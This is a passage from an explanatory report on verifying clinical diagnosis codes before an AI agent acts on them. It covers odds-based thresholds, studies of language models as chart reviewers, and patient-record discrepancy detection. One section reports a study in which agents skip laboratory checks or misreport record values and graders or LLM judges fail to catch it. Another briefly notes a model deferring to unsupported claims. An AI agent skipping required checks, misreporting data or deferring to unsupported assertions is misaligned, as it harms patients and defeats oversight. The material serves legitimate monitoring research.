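The invented code with a PPV of 59% was in 238 patients' records and was correct for 140 of them. If the action is giving a drug with a serious side effect, with H = 9 and B = 3, the threshold is 9 / 12, or 75%. The PPV is below that, so the agent should not act. Treating all 238 patients would do 140 × 3 = 420 units of good and 98 × 9 = 882 units of harm.

A supporting test can change the answer. Its likelihood ratio is how many times more common a positive result is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. To use it, convert the probability to odds and multiply:

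odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The code gives odds of 140 to 98, or 1.43. A positive result on a test with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises them to 7.14, which is a probability of 7.14 / 8.14, or 88%. That is above 75%, so the agent can act.

A test that is positive in 80% of patients with the disease and 16% of patients without it has this ratio. It would divide the 238 patients like this.

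| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and positive test | 112 | 16 | 88% |
| Code and negative test | 28 | 82 | 25% |

Treating only the 128 patients with a positive test does 336 units of good and 144 of harm. Apart from the test itself, the drawback of the check is that 28 patients who have the disease would go untreated. An agent should not delete the codes of patients who test negative, since a quarter of them have the disease. It should pass these cases to someone who can investigate further.

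H and B are judgments, and rough estimates are often enough. With B at 3, the code alone would justify the drug only if H were below about 4.3, and a positive test justifies it for any H up to about 21, so a designer unsure whether the harm is 6 or 12 will reach the same decision either way. Both values have to measure harm and benefit to the patient. If an insurer adds its own revenue to B, the threshold falls even though the drug is no safer.

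The multiplication also assumes that the test result depends on the disease and not on the code. A code that software copied from another code has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence.

*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to an agent's diagnosis. It uses the logarithm of the odds, so each piece of evidence adds to the total or subtracts from it. After each step of the agent's work, a language model rates how well the step fits the clinical guideline for the proposed disease, and a statistical model turns the accumulated ratings into a probability that the diagnosis is right. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, the system consults more guidelines and compares rival diagnoses.

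In one illustration, a patient's history fits an inflamed bowel, an examination without the expected fever and tenderness lowers the probability to one half, and blood tests and a scan raise it again. The AUC was above 0.94 on three diseases, but when the model rated the steps without a guideline, its ratings did not reliably separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. The method also needs past cases with known diagnoses to calibrate the probabilities. If a hospital used its billing codes as those diagnoses, it would be checking the codes against themselves.

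### Language models as chart reviewers

Checking a code requires reading the supporting evidence, and a manual chart review typically costs about $100 per patient. *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* (Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work. The researchers' software collected the symptoms, earlier illnesses, tests and treatments relevant to one disease from a patient's coded data. The model then judged whether the patient had the disease, and the researchers compared its answers with those of human reviewers.

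They tested GPT-4 with several sets of instructions, each adding to the one before. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is calculated from the other two columns.

| Instructions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 98.5% | 3.2% | 1.0 |
| Also discuss the evidence and write a clinical narrative | 97.5% | 19.4% | 1.2 |
| Also remember that a diagnosis alone is not enough | 81.9% | 83.1% | 4.8 |
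| Also follow guidance on uncertain cases | 86.8% | 83.9% | 5.4 |

With the plain question, GPT-4 accepted about 97% of the patients whom the human reviewers had rejected. The researchers saw that it gave too much weight to the recorded diagnoses, which is the error of treating a code as a clinical fact. A check with the plain question is useless, because a "yes" would barely change the 59% probability. Reminding the model that a diagnosis alone was not enough accounted for most of the improvement, and the final instructions were slightly better than the supporting test in the example above. But with the reminder, GPT-4 missed 18.1% of the real cases, up from 2.5%.

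Schuemie and colleagues wrote the instructions while looking at these results, so the figures probably overstate accuracy. On other patients, sensitivity ranged from 78% to 98% and specificity from 48% to 98%, depending on the model and the test set. Reviewing 25,000 patients with GPT-4 cost about $900, or less than four cents each, while human review would cost $2.5 million at the usual price.

GPT-4 is old, and newer models may need less reminding. Designers should still test for the problem, because GPT-5.4 often chose a wrong answer when Linzmayer and Elhadad added an unsupported claim that the answer was correct.

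Models can also read clinical notes, which contain details that coders leave out. In *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models*, Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026) studied 309 cancer patients with codes for lung scarring or inflammation that some cancer drugs cause. Two lung specialists determined which patients had the condition. The researchers then compared 12 openly available models with 20 published claims-based rules.

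| Method | Patients classed as having the disease | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| A leading published rule, claims only | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, notes only | 49.2% | 78.9% |
| Published rule with the highest PPV, claims only | 4.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, claims only | 15.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, claims and notes | 24.3% | 100% |

The combined method was right about 100% of the patients it flagged, but it flagged only about 75. The model that read only notes correctly identified about 120, so the combined method missed at least 45 patients with a potentially fatal complication. An agent could use the combined method to decide on a risky treatment, but it should not assume that the unflagged three-quarters of patients are healthy.

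Checking a code is sometimes not worthwhile. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* covers eosinophilic esophagitis, an allergic inflammation of the gullet. In the validation group, codes alone had a PPV of 97% and a sensitivity of 86%, while the model's own diagnosis had a PPV of 100% and a sensitivity of 75%. A PPV of 97% is already high enough for most actions, so the extra check would mainly exclude patients who have the disease. But the group was small, and the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

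People can also share the work with a model. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to look for infections after surgery at Stanford. It found every infection and correctly cleared 69.4% of the patients without one, cutting manual screening by 66%. Staff would still have to review its many false alarms. The same arrangement would suit checking codes, with a model handling the easy cases and a person reading the others.

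Disagreement between human reviewers also limits how well any model can score. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, a model and a physician listed the symptoms in patients' admission notes and agreed with a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.73 between two physicians. A model that compares codes with notes cannot catch an error that an AI scribe has put into both.

### Checking the agent's steps

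A check is useless if the agent skips it, and a hospital that looks only at the agent's final answers may not notice. Ghafouri (2026) studied this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, using MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with 300 tasks written by physicians, plus 15 added drug-ordering tasks. Ghafouri copied runs that were verifiably correct and put one error into each copy, which gave 416 faulty runs. In 38 of them, Ghafouri deleted the step in which the agent looked up a laboratory result before placing an order.

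The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 because the order and the answer were still right, and it did not check how the agent had reached them. The study then compared the grader with two other checks. One was an ordinary program with access to the full record, which used fixed rules to check, for example, whether the agent had the right patient and had looked up the required result. The other was a panel of six language models acting as judges.

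| Planted error | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Value from the record misreported | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All 416 errors | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader did well elsewhere because it had the correct answers to compare with, which a hospital does not have for its real patients. The rule-based checker and the majority of judges did not use those answers, and together caught 97% of the errors.

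The judges' accuracy depended heavily on what they could see. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. They needed the agent's steps and, above all, the data that the record system had returned. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at detecting misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 cases in which a judge had wrongly passed a run. In nine of them, the judge had noted in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record.

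False alarms are the main ongoing problem. If one run in 100 is faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings are real, and if five in 100 are faulty, 63% are. Staff who must check three false warnings for each real one may stop reading the warnings. A rule-based program is cheaper to run and easier to predict, but it catches only the errors that someone thought to write a rule for.

The study used short tasks in a single simulated system, and each faulty run had one error. It also leaves out the most important case for billing codes, a false diagnosis in the record. As in EHR-RobustGym, the record served as the truth, so the checker would not flag an order based on a false diagnosis.

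A designer could add a rule that any order based on a diagnosis must come after a search for the result that would confirm it or rule it out. For the man with the false clot, the agent would have to open the scan report. The rule should not be hard to write, because it closely resembles the one that caught all 38 skipped laboratory checks. But it can prove only that the agent opened the report. The judges would have to assess whether the agent understood it, and misreported values were the error they caught least often.

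### Asking the patient

Asking the man about his clot costs one message, and the FDA's guidance allows researchers to include a patient survey in a definition.

How much a patient's answer helps depends on the disease. Most people remember being told that they had a clot in the lung. If 95% of patients who had one and 5% of other patients say yes, a "no" lowers the probability of a past clot from 59% to 7%. Many patients with early kidney disease do not know they have it. If only 40% of those with the disease and 2% of those without it say yes, a "no" lowers the probability only from 59% to 47%. These percentages are invented, but they show why an agent can reasonably hold back a blood thinner when a patient says they never had a clot, and why it should not delete a kidney diagnosis on the patient's word.

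A patient who heard "we think it's a clot" in the hospital may answer yes to "Have you had a clot in your lung?", so it is better to ask whether a scan confirmed the clot and whether a doctor later told them to stop treatment. Some patients will not reply, and an agent should not count silence as agreement.

The agent then has to decide how to use the answer. GPT-5.4 gave almost no weight to a plain statement when it seemed to come from a patient. Many memory systems for AI assistants make the opposite mistake, replacing what they have stored with whatever the user said last. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026), by Pugh, Yang and colleagues at the health technology company Verily, describes a system that avoids both mistakes by storing the patient's account and the clinical record separately, so that neither overwrites the other. When a patient mentions something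 relevant, a language model compares it with the record and labels it as agreement, a contradiction, a gap in the record or nothing of clinical interest. It also identifies the record entries involved and estimates how serious the conflict is.

Pugh and colleagues tested the system on conversations for 26 patients, made up of 432 real text-message sessions with health coaches and 243 invented ones. Each invented session contained a planted discrepancy, such as a patient who had stopped taking a drug. The system found 84.4% of the discrepancies when given an accurate summary of what the patient had said, and 70.8% when it had to extract the facts from the conversation itself. It had sometimes stored a remark about a particular drug as a general note on lifestyle, losing the drug's name.

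The newer GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o, finding 73.3% of conflicts when given accurate summaries and 56.4% without them. It was more cautious about declaring a conflict. A hospital therefore cannot assume that upgrading the model improves the check.

The patients' records were synthetic. A language model wrote the planted scenarios and labeled each one for seriousness and risk to the patient, and no clinician reviewed the labels. The results show that software can notice many conflicts between a patient's words and a record, but they do not show how often real patients are right when they disagree with their records. The researchers did not study what should happen after the software finds a conflict, leaving that for later work.

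When the patient is right, the record still needs correcting. Under US privacy rules (HIPAA), patients can ask a doctor, hospital or insurer to amend their information, and the organization normally has 60 days to respond. It may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, and the man's hospital could argue that his is, because it coded his stay as the rules required. He could then file a statement of disagreement, which the hospital would have to attach to the disputed entry, but an agent that reads only the diagnosis field would not see it.
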